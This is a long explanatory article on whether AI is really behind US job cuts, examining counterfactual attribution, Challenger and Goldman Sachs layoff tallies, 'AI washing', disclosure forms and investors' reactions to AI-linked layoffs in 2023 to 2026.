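# Blaming AI for job losses: why the explanation is popular and how it is tested

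## What does it mean to say that AI caused a job loss?

Since 2023 a growing number of companies have named artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason for laying people off or hiring fewer of them. They mostly mean generative AI, software that writes text and computer code on request, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Many economists doubt this explanation and point to higher interest rates, overhiring during the pandemic, and other ordinary causes. The dispute is about attribution, meaning a claim by a firm, commentator or study about what caused a job loss. An attribution can be wrong because it blames AI for losses it did not cause or misses losses it did cause.

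In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, the figures for late 2026 seem hard to reconcile. Employers attributed 28% of the job cuts they announced in November to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which drew on a monthly tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Yet unemployment fell that month to 4%, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), published by the news site Axios. A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put it at 4.6%. If AI were replacing people in large numbers, one would expect unemployment to rise, but it fell even though employers shed 6,000 jobs that month.

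### The American job market in late 2026

Part of the puzzle comes from treating layoffs, unfilled vacancies and unemployment as one thing. A layoff ends a job that somebody holds. When an employer leaves a vacancy unfilled, or never advertises it, nobody loses a job, but somebody who would have been hired is not. Unemployment describes a person's situation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) defines the unemployed as people who have no work, are available for it and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks (people awaiting recall from a layoff need not look). In October 2026, 7.1 million people were unemployed, and fewer than half of them, 3.2 million, had lost a job or come to the end of a temporary one. Most of the others were returning to the search after time away or looking for a first job. A further 6 million people wanted a job but fell outside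 the definition.

The unemployment rate can therefore drop because people stop looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes November's fall to a shrinking labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one. It shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Lower immigration also means fewer newcomers looking for work, so the economy may need to create far fewer jobs than it once did to keep unemployment low, Brown notes.

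The loss of 6,000 jobs deserves little weight. It comes from a survey of employers in which, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only a monthly change of about 122,000 or more is statistically significant. Revisions can also be larger than the change first reported. The Bureau's estimate of job growth in September went from 29,000 to 60,000 and then down to 3,000. Generative AI is also an unlikely cause of the November losses in leisure and hospitality, which lost 31,000 jobs, and government, which lost 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, which Rainey attributes partly to the huge sums going into AI.

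Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October employers hired new workers at a rate of 3.4% of employment and laid off 1%, which is close to a historic low. First-time claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 over four weeks in early November, which Goldman Sachs economists quoted in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called the lowest level in the history of the series. People who already have jobs are mostly keeping them, but it is difficult to get one.

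Rainey quotes two economists who disagree about what the low hiring rate means. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, a research firm, called the November figures "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers cannot find more people. Heather Long, chief economist of Navy Federal Credit Union, called them "shockingly weak". Wage growth supports Long's reading, since employers short of workers usually raise pay, and hourly pay had risen only 3% in a year against inflation of 3.7%. There is also some evidence for Weinberg's view. The job openings rate reached 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024, although the hiring rate did not change. Irwin found the increase in openings concentrated in finance and in professional and business services, which include some of the white-collar work that seems most vulnerable to AI.

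When a firm drops a vacancy, there is no announcement and no benefit claim. In a Financial Times article that The Irish Times reprinted, Lisa Simon, chief economist of the workforce data company Revelio Labs, said that she did not find the big layoff announcements very credible, but also that AI was "enabling a lot of the hiring decline". Both can be true, so a researcher who looked only at layoffs could wrongly rule out an AI effect that appears in the hiring figures.

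### Cause as a comparison with what would have happened

Saying that AI caused a job loss means that the job would still exist if AI had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. Economists call this imagined alternative the counterfactual. Because nobody can observe it, they have to estimate it, usually from similar firms or workers that AI affected less.

Suppose a firm with 1,000 staff installs a chatbot and dismisses 100 people who used to answer customers' questions. If falling sales would have forced it to dismiss 70 of them anyway, AI caused 30 of the losses, even if the press release names AI for all 100. Now suppose another firm keeps exactly 1,000 staff but would have grown to 1,100 without AI. It has laid nobody off, and AI has still cost 100 jobs there. The announced number is too high in one case and too low in the other. (Some losses have two causes, either of which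 alone would have been too weak, and then no clean split exists.)

Whether AI caused a job loss also depends on whether we imagine removing only the firm's own AI tools or AI altogether. According to The Irish Times, many of the layoffs of 2026 came from software companies whose share prices had dropped in a sell-off triggered by AI. Such a firm might have made the same layoffs without any AI tools of its own, but if AI did not exist, investors would not have had that reason to sell. People who argue about whether AI caused these losses often have different comparisons in mind.

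A job lost at one firm does not necessarily reduce total employment. The dismissed worker may find another job, and spending on AI also creates some jobs, as the manufacturing figures suggest.

### Three things "because of AI" can mean

A company that says it is cutting jobs because of AI may mean that AI now does the work. *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026) describes how Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, eliminated 4,000 customer-support roles in 2025 and credited its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most people take "because of AI" to mean this, and it is the easiest claim to check in principle, since customers still ask questions and one can see whether software answers them.

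The company may instead mean that it expects AI to do the work later. The computer maker HP said its AI initiatives would lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts by 2028. A cut made before the technology has taken over the work is an anticipatory cut, and such cuts appear to be common. Rumage cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI efficiencies, while 2% said they had made large reductions because of AI they had actually put to use. The shares are not quite comparable, because the 60% covers reductions of any size, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that firms have made more cuts because of what they expect from AI than because of what it already does. The cause of an anticipatory cut is strictly a belief about AI, since without that belief the worker would still have the job, whether or not the belief turns out to be right.

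The remaining possibility is that the firm is moving money from payroll to AI spending. Atlassian, an Australian maker of workplace software, said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". AI need not take over the work of the people who leave, and some of that work may stop. AI is still a cause by the counterfactual test, just as a new factory would be if a firm cut staff to pay for it.

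Companies seldom say which of these they mean. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 workers in February 2026, its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building", could do more. He could have meant finished tools or planned ones. The software company Oracle cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 because of increased investment in AI. A former employee quoted in a Financial Times article in The Irish Times said that staff had also been under pressure to use AI, and that by using it they were training their eventual replacement. By that account, the layoffs involved both a shift of money to AI and a bet on future automation.

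The reason for a job cut affects whether the job is likely to come back. If software already does the work, the job is probably gone for good. A firm that cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work may have to rehire if the tools fall short, and a firm that cut jobs to pay for AI may rehire when its AI spending slows.

### The other causes, and when they arrived

Several other shocks hit the same job market within a few years of ChatGPT's release, some of them just before it.

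In 2021 and 2022 American technology companies had plenty of venture capital and outbid one another for staff. Many hired more people than their later business could support. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group told Rumage that "there was never enough demand to justify that". A firm in this position would have cut jobs eventually with or without AI.

In March 2022 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates from near zero, and by the summer of 2023 its main rate was above 5%. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive. They also make profits far in the future worth less today, which hurts young companies that depend on investors' money while they grow. This cause was still present in late 2026. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak month to employers' struggles with elevated interest rates and inflation,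 and the Fed looked likely to raise rates again in December.

US tax law also changed that year. Section 174 of the tax code had let companies deduct the cost of research, including programmers' salaries, in the year they spent the money. For tax years beginning in 2022 or later, they had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, with only a tenth of the cost deductible in the first. A small software firm with $1 million of revenue and $1 million of programmers' pay would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, leaving $900,000 of taxable income and a tax bill of $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate, despite making no profit. The change made programmers in particular more expensive to employ. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

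ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, after all of these had begun. The job openings rate peaked at 7.5% in March 2022, the month of the Fed's first interest rate increase and eight months before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot have started the decline. AI may still have deepened or prolonged it, but any such effect was probably small at first because, as Rumage points out, most companies did not build chatbots into their operations until years after the launch.

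Two more shocks came in 2025. In April the Trump administration placed tariffs on imports from nearly every country, raising costs for firms that buy abroad. By December the official jobs release, quoted in *November Employment Report* on the economics blog Calculated Risk (2025), described payrolls as having "shown little net change since April". The timing fits the tariffs, but also other explanations. The second shock was the government's reduction of its own workforce. Federal employment fell by 162,000 in October 2025 alone, when people who had accepted deferred resignation offers came off the payroll, according to National Mortgage News' *US payrolls rise 64,000 after October drop, unemployment up*. AI clearly did not cause that drop. The federal cuts also distort comparisons between years. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 41% fewer announced cuts in the first eleven months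 of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and more than half of that drop comes from government, where announced cuts fell by 92%.

The effects of AI are hardest to separate from those of the other causes at work in 2022, because they fall on many of the same people. Technology firms had hired too many programmers and other staff, depended more than other employers on low interest rates, and could no longer deduct these workers' pay from their taxable income immediately. The same workers are also among those whose tasks generative AI handles best. A simple comparison of their employment before and after November 2022 therefore combines the effects of all four causes.

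### AI washing

Critics accuse a company of "AI washing" when they think it has blamed AI for job cuts that it made mainly for other reasons. Rumage describes this as a recent use of the term, which is modelled on greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is, and first meant exaggerating the AI in a product or service. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, penalised two investment advisers for AI washing in this older sense, because they had made misleading statements about their use of AI. The older kind misleads customers and investors about what a firm sells, while the newer kind misleads workers and the public, and perhaps investors too, about why people lost their jobs.

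It is not always clear which job cuts count as AI washing. The research firm Forrester defines the term as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". This covers a company that invents an AI plan to hide that it is cutting jobs because of poor sales. Depending on how one reads "financially motivated", it may also cover a company whose managers sincerely expect AI to do the work by next year and want the savings now. Those managers may be rash, but they are not giving a false reason.

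It can be hard to tell whether AI caused a job loss. In 2026 the Australian airline Qantas announced that it would cut 850 jobs and send some corporate functions overseas, as part of what it presented as an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the Australian Services Union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The jobs may be going abroad because labour is cheaper there, because AI has made the work simple enough to move, or both. The test is whether Qantas would have moved the work without AI, which neither the announcement nor the accusation establishes.

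The monthly count of AI-related job cuts by Challenger, Gray & Christmas reflects the reasons employers give and is not an independent measure of what drove each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautions. Suppose two software firms each dismiss 500 programmers, one because its AI tools now write much of the code and the other because it hired 500 too many in 2021. Both use AI tools and save the same amount, so both can issue identical press releases blaming AI, and an outsider could not tell from the releases which one is true.

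## How many job cuts are blamed on AI, and who is counting?

Most published figures for AI layoffs in the United States come from the monthly tally by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. By the end of November 2026 it had counted 214,218 job cuts that employers had blamed on AI since 2023. There is no official count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers every month how many people they have laid off, but in 2013 budget cuts ended its programme for collecting the reasons for mass layoffs.

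### How the Challenger count works

The firm counts announcements of planned job cuts. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges and publishes notes on economic data, describes the raw material as mass layoff data from state labour departments. In October 2025 the firm tracked nearly 450 separate plans, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). They covered 153,074 jobs, or about 340 per plan. (The firm sometimes writes that employers cited AI in so many thousand "job cut announcements", but the number refers to jobs.)

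Each job cut is counted under one reason, based on what the employer said. *Challenger Report December 2025* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) lists 28 reasons, and their totals add up exactly to the year's 1,206,374 cuts. So if a company cuts 500 jobs both because sales have fallen and because AI lets it manage without those people, the cuts have to appear under one reason or the other.

The headings "closing", "restructuring" and "cost-cutting" describe what the employer did more than why, and together they made up a third of the 2025 total. They would include a company that restructured because of AI but never mentioned it, as well as one that restructured because it had run out of money. Another 21,918 cuts had no stated reason. A separate heading, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", had 20,219 cuts. If the firm had counted those under AI, its AI total for 2025 would have been 75,055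 instead of 54,836.

A cut enters the count in the month it is announced, even if it will take years to carry out. In November 2026, for example, the household goods company Procter & Gamble said it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts by consumer products companies that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, up from 1,380. Procter & Gamble's announcement probably accounts for most of both increases. Because the company tied the plan to automation, the announcement may also account for much of the month's AI total, although automating factories and warehouses can involve robots and older software as well as generative AI.

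If Procter & Gamble later drops the plan, the November figure will probably not change. O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, an entry in an older handbook of economic indicators, notes that Challenger does not revise released data. Not every cut is a dismissal, since some employers count staff who will accept an early retirement offer.

### The series since 2023

Employers blamed AI for 16,989 cuts in 2023 and 2024 together, and for 54,836 in 2025, under 5% of that year's total. In the first eleven months of 2026 they blamed it for 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's figures. That is 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

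The growth was very uneven. The table gives Challenger's figures for 2026. Some monthly figures come from subtracting one running total from another.

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
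| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

An article written in June could have accurately reported that AI was behind two in five job cuts in the latest month, and one written in early November could have accurately reported one in thirty. November's figure was more than 16 times October's, though the technology did not change that much in four weeks. A few large employers can shift the share substantially because there are only a few hundred job-cut plans each month.

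The kind of employer that blames AI seems to have changed. In May, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts, almost the same number as all employers blamed on AI that month. In November, technology companies announced only 6,949, so at least two-thirds of the 20,992 cuts blamed on AI that month came from other industries. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told The Hill, in a report reprinted by Inland News Today, that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans. CFi.CN gives the insurer Allstate as an example. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record.

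Employers announced 692,510 job cuts for all reasons over the eleven months. The 41% drop from 2025 is due in large part to that year's federal cuts, so earlier years make a fairer comparison. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Drives Highest Job Cuts in Technology Sector Since August 2024* (2026) made the same point in June, when the 2026 total was about level with 2024. Through November, the 2026 total was 4% below 2024 and within 1% of the 686,860 cuts in 2023.

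Employers announced almost the same number of job cuts in 2023 and 2026, although they barely mentioned AI in 2023 and blamed it for more than 142,000 cuts in 2026. That makes it harder to read the AI figures as extra layoffs. Challenger's figures are consistent with AI having replaced causes that faded, such as the correction after the hiring boom, but also with employers now saying "AI" where they would once have said "restructuring".

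Andy Challenger said in April that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". The job cuts attributed to AI therefore include cuts by employers that are reducing payroll to pay for AI, as well as by those that have automated the work.

### Why Goldman Sachs has a different total

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 15,000 more than Challenger's count through October, 193,226. Challenger's higher total of 214,218 includes November.

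The gap between the Goldman and Challenger totals dates from before May 2026. Goldman had counted 136,000 cuts through April, according to Fortune (2026). Challenger had counted 120,960, about 15,000 fewer, based on subtracting May and June from the running total of 173,568 through June that Blumenfeld gives. Both totals then grew by about 72,000 between the end of April and the end of October, and their counts for October were nearly the same, at 1,200 for Goldman and 1,265 for Challenger.

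Goldman may be working from much the same announcements but have sorted some of the earlier ones differently. Challenger filed 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" in 2025, enough to produce the gap if Goldman counted most of them as AI. This guess fits the size of the gap, but the gap could have another cause.

The two totals don't independently confirm each other. Like the other total, Goldman's includes a layoff only if a company announced it and named AI as the reason, so an employer that gives a false reason distorts both.

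### Set against all layoffs

The official numbers are much bigger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) asks a sample of employers how many people they hired and how many left. It covers every layoff and discharge, including firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs. October's layoff rate of 1% is about 1.6 million people, out of about 160 million American payroll jobs.

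In October, Challenger counted 43,994 announced job cuts, equal to less than 3% of that month's layoffs in JOLTS. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 of the announced cuts, equal to less than 0.1% of JOLTS layoffs. If November had about as many layoffs as October, the 20,992 cuts blamed on AI in November would equal a little over 1% of that month's layoffs. The comparison is rough because the announced cuts will happen over months or years, while JOLTS counts people who have already been laid off.

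So the 28% for November is a share of only the layoffs that employers announced, which are a small and unusual group. Nobody knows whether AI plays a larger or smaller part in the rest. Most of the rest probably have nothing to do with AI, since they include builders whose project has ended and shop staff let go after a busy season.

Comparing AI job cuts with total layoffs can also make the cuts look too small. The economy lays off 1.6 million people in an ordinary month, but most of them are hired again somewhere. If AI permanently removed 13,000 office jobs a month, about the average of Challenger's AI count in 2026, the loss would barely show up in JOLTS. After three years, though, there would be nearly half a million fewer such jobs, with the losses concentrated in a few occupations such as customer service and graphic design.

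New claims for unemployment benefits are very low, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of layoffs of any kind. The low number is weaker evidence about AI layoffs in particular, because well-paid staff who leave with severance may claim late or not at all.

### What announcements miss

A design studio that lays off two of its five illustrators will not issue a press release. It will not file a legal notice either, because the federal law on mass layoffs generally applies only to employers with at least 100 staff. Large employers can also keep cuts small by dismissing a few people at a time throughout the year. The jobs website Glassdoor calls these "forever layoffs", and Fortune (2025) reported that they mostly stay out of the headlines.

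Jobs that employers leave unfilled are probably the bigger omission, and Goldman's tally leaves them out too. The Miami Herald (2026) cites a June 2026 survey by GMAC, the council that runs the main entrance exam for business schools, in which one in three employers said they had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring. The survey does not measure how many roles each employer replaced, and employers who recruit business graduates are not typical.

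Goldman's own researchers have found some signs of the same thing. Ronnie Walker, a senior economist there, reviewed what nearly all the companies in the S&P 500 share index said when reporting their results for the third quarter of 2025. Companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut their job openings more sharply that year than the others, Fortune (2025) reported, although Walker found no link between AI exposure and jobs across the economy. The companies that talk most about AI are often technology firms, which had other reasons to hire less, so the difference in openings is only suggestive.

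By June 2026, a model by Goldman's economists put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Goldman's tally of announced AI layoffs has averaged about 5,000 a month since May 2023. Unlike the tally, the model includes hires that were never made and subtracts jobs that AI helped create. Its result depends on its assumptions, but if it is roughly right, counting announced layoffs misses a good part of AI's effect on jobs.

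Announcements can therefore both overstate and understate the effect of AI, and no one has measured either error well enough to say which is larger.

### The same question in a press release, a legal notice and a survey

Employers give different reasons for job cuts to different audiences. In a press release or on an earnings call, where managers discuss results with investors, a company chooses its own words and nobody checks the reason. This favours explanations that make the cuts sound planned, and it allows a company to leave out falling sales. Mentions of AI have become common there. Fortune reported in June 2026 that 24% of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of most listed American companies, had mentioned AI and labour together on their first-quarter calls. Among the index's information technology companies, more than half of those that reported third-quarter results did so.

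New York State requires employers with at least 50 full-time staff there to give 90 days' warning of a large layoff. In March 2025 the state added a question to the notice form asking whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoffs and, if so, which technology. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies had filed notices since then and that none had ticked the box. They included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, both of which had said publicly that AI would reduce their need for staff.

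The empty boxes do not show that these companies lied, either in public or on the form. The box covers particular layoffs at particular sites, while the public remarks were about the whole workforce and often the future. A company that dismissed people to pay for data centres could also leave the box empty in good faith, because no technology had taken over their work. Still, a result of zero is suspicious. Some of those 160 companies probably had at least one team that was smaller because of software, and a lawyer filling in the form has good reason to leave the box empty, since a tick invites questions from officials, unions and reporters, while an empty box is very hard to disprove. The form therefore probably hides real AI layoffs, just as companies probably exaggerate them in press releases.

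Surveys are the most credible of the three settings as far as motive is concerned, because executives gain nothing by impressing economists who will publish only averages. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in February 2026. Tangermann (2026) reports in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* that more than 90% said AI had had no impact on employment at their own firm over the past three years, and 89% saw no impact on labour productivity.

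The 90% figure is compatible with the Challenger count, though. Challenger finds a few hundred plans a month in a country with millions of employers, so even if AI were behind every one of them, nearly all executives could still truthfully report no effect. The question was also about total employment at the firm, so an executive whose company had dropped 50 support staff and hired 50 engineers could answer "no impact". And executives may not notice if AI slightly slows hiring in several departments.

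The Irish Times reported that the same executives expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over the next three years. Applied to American payrolls, that small percentage would come to about 1.1 million jobs, or 31,000 a month, more than double the monthly average of AI cuts in Challenger's count for 2026.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks businesses in New York and northern New Jersey similar questions. In its 2025 survey, about 1% of service firms said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, but 13% expected to do so in the next six. Expected AI layoffs have tended to exceed actual ones, and surveys about the coming year can produce very high forecasts, such as the one in Fortune's *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*. Challenger's AI count for the first eleven months of 2026 was 2.6 times its count for all of 2025, well short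 of nine times, although finance chiefs may have been thinking of cuts that companies would not announce.

In October 2025, Goldman Sachs asked its investment bankers about their clients, and the bankers said 11% were actively cutting jobs because of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*). Bankers hear more than the public does, but mostly from the same executives, and a bank's clients are larger than the average firm.

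### Could the law make employers answer?

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI. They would also report how many people they had hired because of it, how many they were retraining, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results. The bill went to the Senate's labour committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

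The bill would cover unfilled vacancies, which the Challenger count omits, and jobs that AI creates. It would also have every large company answer the same question, instead of relying on those that volunteer the information. It would not cover small private firms.

A harder problem is that even a willing employer may be unable to answer accurately. Suppose an insurer with 400 claims handlers introduces software to read claims. Over the next year, 60 handlers leave, the insurer replaces none of them, and it also sells fewer policies. Its personnel department knows that 60 people left and how many claims each remaining handler deals with, but not how many of the 60 it would have replaced without the software, which is the number the government wants. One manager might honestly report 60 and another none. The question about vacancies is even harder to answer, because the employer must count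 jobs it never created.

Penalties for false answers would probably not help much, because a regulator could seldom prove that an answer was false. If New York's experience is a guide, most companies would report zero, and people might then take the official figure as proof that AI eliminates no jobs. That could be more misleading than Challenger's count, which at least is not presented as official.

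A better form would ask for facts that a company can look up, such as whether software was already handling the work before the layoff, what share of it, and whether the remaining work went to other staff, a contractor or another country. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that workplace AI projects fail when they start from what a company can automate instead of from a business problem. The article concludes from this that a plan that doesn't specify which work will be redesigned looks a lot like plain cost cutting. Employers could answer questions like these without guessing what would have happened if they hadn't used AI, and researchers could estimate that by comparing them with other firms.

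## Why would a company name AI if something else was the cause?

An employer that lays people off has to give a reason, even if it cannot work out how many of the jobs AI eliminated. That reason affects what investors, staff and politicians think of its managers, and naming AI can improve the opinion of some of these groups and worsen that of others.

### What a company gains by naming AI

A layoff is usually bad news about a company. Firms with growing sales tend to need more people, so when one dismisses a tenth of its staff, investors suspect that customers are buying less or that managers hired too many people a few years earlier. Managers know the cause, but investors see only the announcement and, some weeks later, accounts that combine the effects of many causes. If the company says that AI lets fewer people do the same work, the layoff suggests lower costs and steady sales instead.

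Blaming AI also shifts responsibility from managers' own decisions, such as hiring too many people in 2021, to a development outside their control. Jason Schloetzer, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, told Quartz that naming AI makes an executive look like "a visionary instead of someone cleaning up their own mess". Schloetzer added that the claim is hard to disprove because AI's effects are complicated.

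Some firms may also blame AI to avoid a quarrel with the government. Employers blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 job cuts in 2025, far fewer than they blamed on AI, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of 'AI‑washing' job cuts*, which summarises an article in The Guardian. Martha Gimbel, head of the Budget Lab at Yale University, suggested that firms may fear the political consequences of mentioning tariffs. The low tariff figure is weak evidence for this, since a company hurt by tariffs could truthfully blame the economy instead.

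Managers may also tie layoffs to AI to push their remaining staff to use it. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that the journalist Diane Brady holds this view of chief executives. The software company IgniteTech explicitly tied jobs to AI use, replacing nearly 80% of its workforce after staff resisted a company-wide push to adopt AI. Those people would probably still have their jobs if AI did not exist, although no software took over their work.

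### Why the claim should lose its value

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 when it announces it will cut a tenth of its staff. Half the companies that make such cuts have found a real saving, which makes their shares worth $110. The other half have weak sales, which makes their shares worth $80. Investors who cannot tell the two groups apart will pay the average, $95.

If investors believe any company that names AI, a company with weak sales gets $110 by naming AI and $80 by telling the truth. Naming AI costs nothing, so every company with weak sales does it. Investors eventually notice, and the claim is then worth only $95 because companies make it whether or not it is true. Economists call a message like this cheap talk.

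At that point, a company with weak sales still gains $15 by naming AI, because its shares would fall to $80 if it admitted the truth. The company with a real saving loses $15 because it cannot prove its case. Managers may therefore keep naming AI long after investors have stopped believing it, and a share price that fails to rise does not show that they have lost the motive.

The claim that AI caused job cuts becomes informative again if it is riskier for a company to make when it is false. The company could, for example, publish how many customer questions its software answers, or promise a profit margin it could reach only if the software worked.

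Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, described research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced because share prices rose on such news, but never carried out. Cappelli said investors realised what was happening a few decades ago, and prices stopped rising. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, quotes his advice to read past the headline of an AI layoff to the text, where the company often says only that it expects AI to cover the work.

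### What share prices have done

Investors used to welcome layoffs that were part of a strategic restructuring and sell the shares of companies that cut jobs because sales were falling. In *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, Clifford (2025) reports that the bank's analysts found this had changed by late 2025. Most of the recent increase in layoff announcements came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation, but their shares fell by an average of 2%. The shares of those that cited restructuring fell even more.

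The analysts thought investors did not believe the companies. Capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster at the firms announcing layoffs than at comparable firms in their industries, and profits had grown more slowly. That pattern fits companies that need to save money and would rather not say so. It also fits companies that are borrowing to build data centres and cutting payroll to help pay for them. In that case AI is a cause of the layoffs, though not by doing the workers' jobs, as most people would assume.

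Mark Ma, who teaches business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied the question using five years of data on American listed companies. They combined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs with thousands of financial reports and millions of Glassdoor employee reviews. Companies announced AI-related job cuts more often as they announced more AI investments, and some cut staff first to free up money for AI. Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero. Shares fell or barely moved after more than half of the announcements, but jumped at a few companies, such as Block.

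The business channel CNBC tracked 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25% on average, according to Briefs.co. Nike was down about 35% and Salesforce about 32%. Headlines such as TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), from a Taiwanese report of the same count, presented this as investors rejecting AI layoffs.

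CNBC's count supports much less than that. If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more of the 23 would have fallen about a third of the time. The 25% average leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall. The count also covers the weeks or months after each announcement, when many software companies lost value for reasons unrelated to their layoffs. Ma's and Goldman's figures are better evidence because they measure reactions to the announcements.

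Both suggest that investors do not reward AI layoffs on average, as one would expect if companies had come to make the claim whether or not it was true. They don't show whether naming AI helps a company that is in trouble. Testing that would require comparing its share price with the price it would have had after admitting to weak sales. If the shares would have fallen 6% after the admission but fell only 2% after the company named AI, the excuse reduced the loss by 4 percentage points.

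### The Oxford Economics note

Economists at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics wrote in a research note on 7 January 2026 that they suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". They argued that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or excessive hiring.

Lichtenberg describes three pieces of evidence in the note. First, from January to November 2025, employers blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000 job cuts and AI for only about 55,000, a tiny part of all layoffs. Second, if AI were replacing people on a large scale, the remaining workers would each be producing more, but growth in output per worker had slowed. Third, the note attributed high unemployment among recent graduates, which peaked at 5.5% in March 2025, to a weak economy and an oversupply of people with degrees.

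The productivity test is a good argument against the idea that AI was replacing workers throughout the economy in 2025, but a weaker argument that companies were making excuses. The 55,000 job cuts attributed to AI amount to about 0.03% of American payrolls. Even if software had fully taken over all of that work, output per worker would have risen by about 0.03%, too little to show up in national figures. The test would therefore give the same result whether all 55,000 attributions were true or all were false.

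The note gives little evidence about anticipatory cuts either, because a company that sincerely expected AI to take over the work next year would also have had no AI productivity gains to show in January 2026. Oxford Economics hedged its claim with "we suspect" and "some firms", and it offered no evidence from inside a company.

### What hiring managers admitted

A poll seemed to show that most companies use AI as an excuse. Resume.org, which helps people write résumés, surveyed 1,000 American hiring managers in December 2025. Its press release, *The Great Turnover* (2026), reported that 59% "admit they emphasize AI when explaining hiring freezes or layoffs" because this is received better than citing financial constraints. Many articles have since quoted the figure as proof.

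According to HR Dive, the full report describes companies that present layoffs or slower hiring as AI-driven because this "plays better with stakeholders than saying the real reason is financial constraints". That description combines three claims: that the company stresses AI, that it does so for appearance's sake, and that the real reason is money. Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026) quotes figures showing that only 17% of respondents said their company did exactly this, while another 42% said it did so somewhat. A manager whose company had cut jobs partly because of AI and partly to save money, but had talked more about AI, could fairly answer "somewhat", so that answer does not show that the company gave a false reason.

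Nine per cent of the same managers said AI had fully replaced some roles, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45% said it had had little or no effect on staffing. Since 59% stressed AI and 45% saw little or no effect from it, at least 4% must be in both groups. The overlap could be as large as 45%, and the published results don't give the exact figure.

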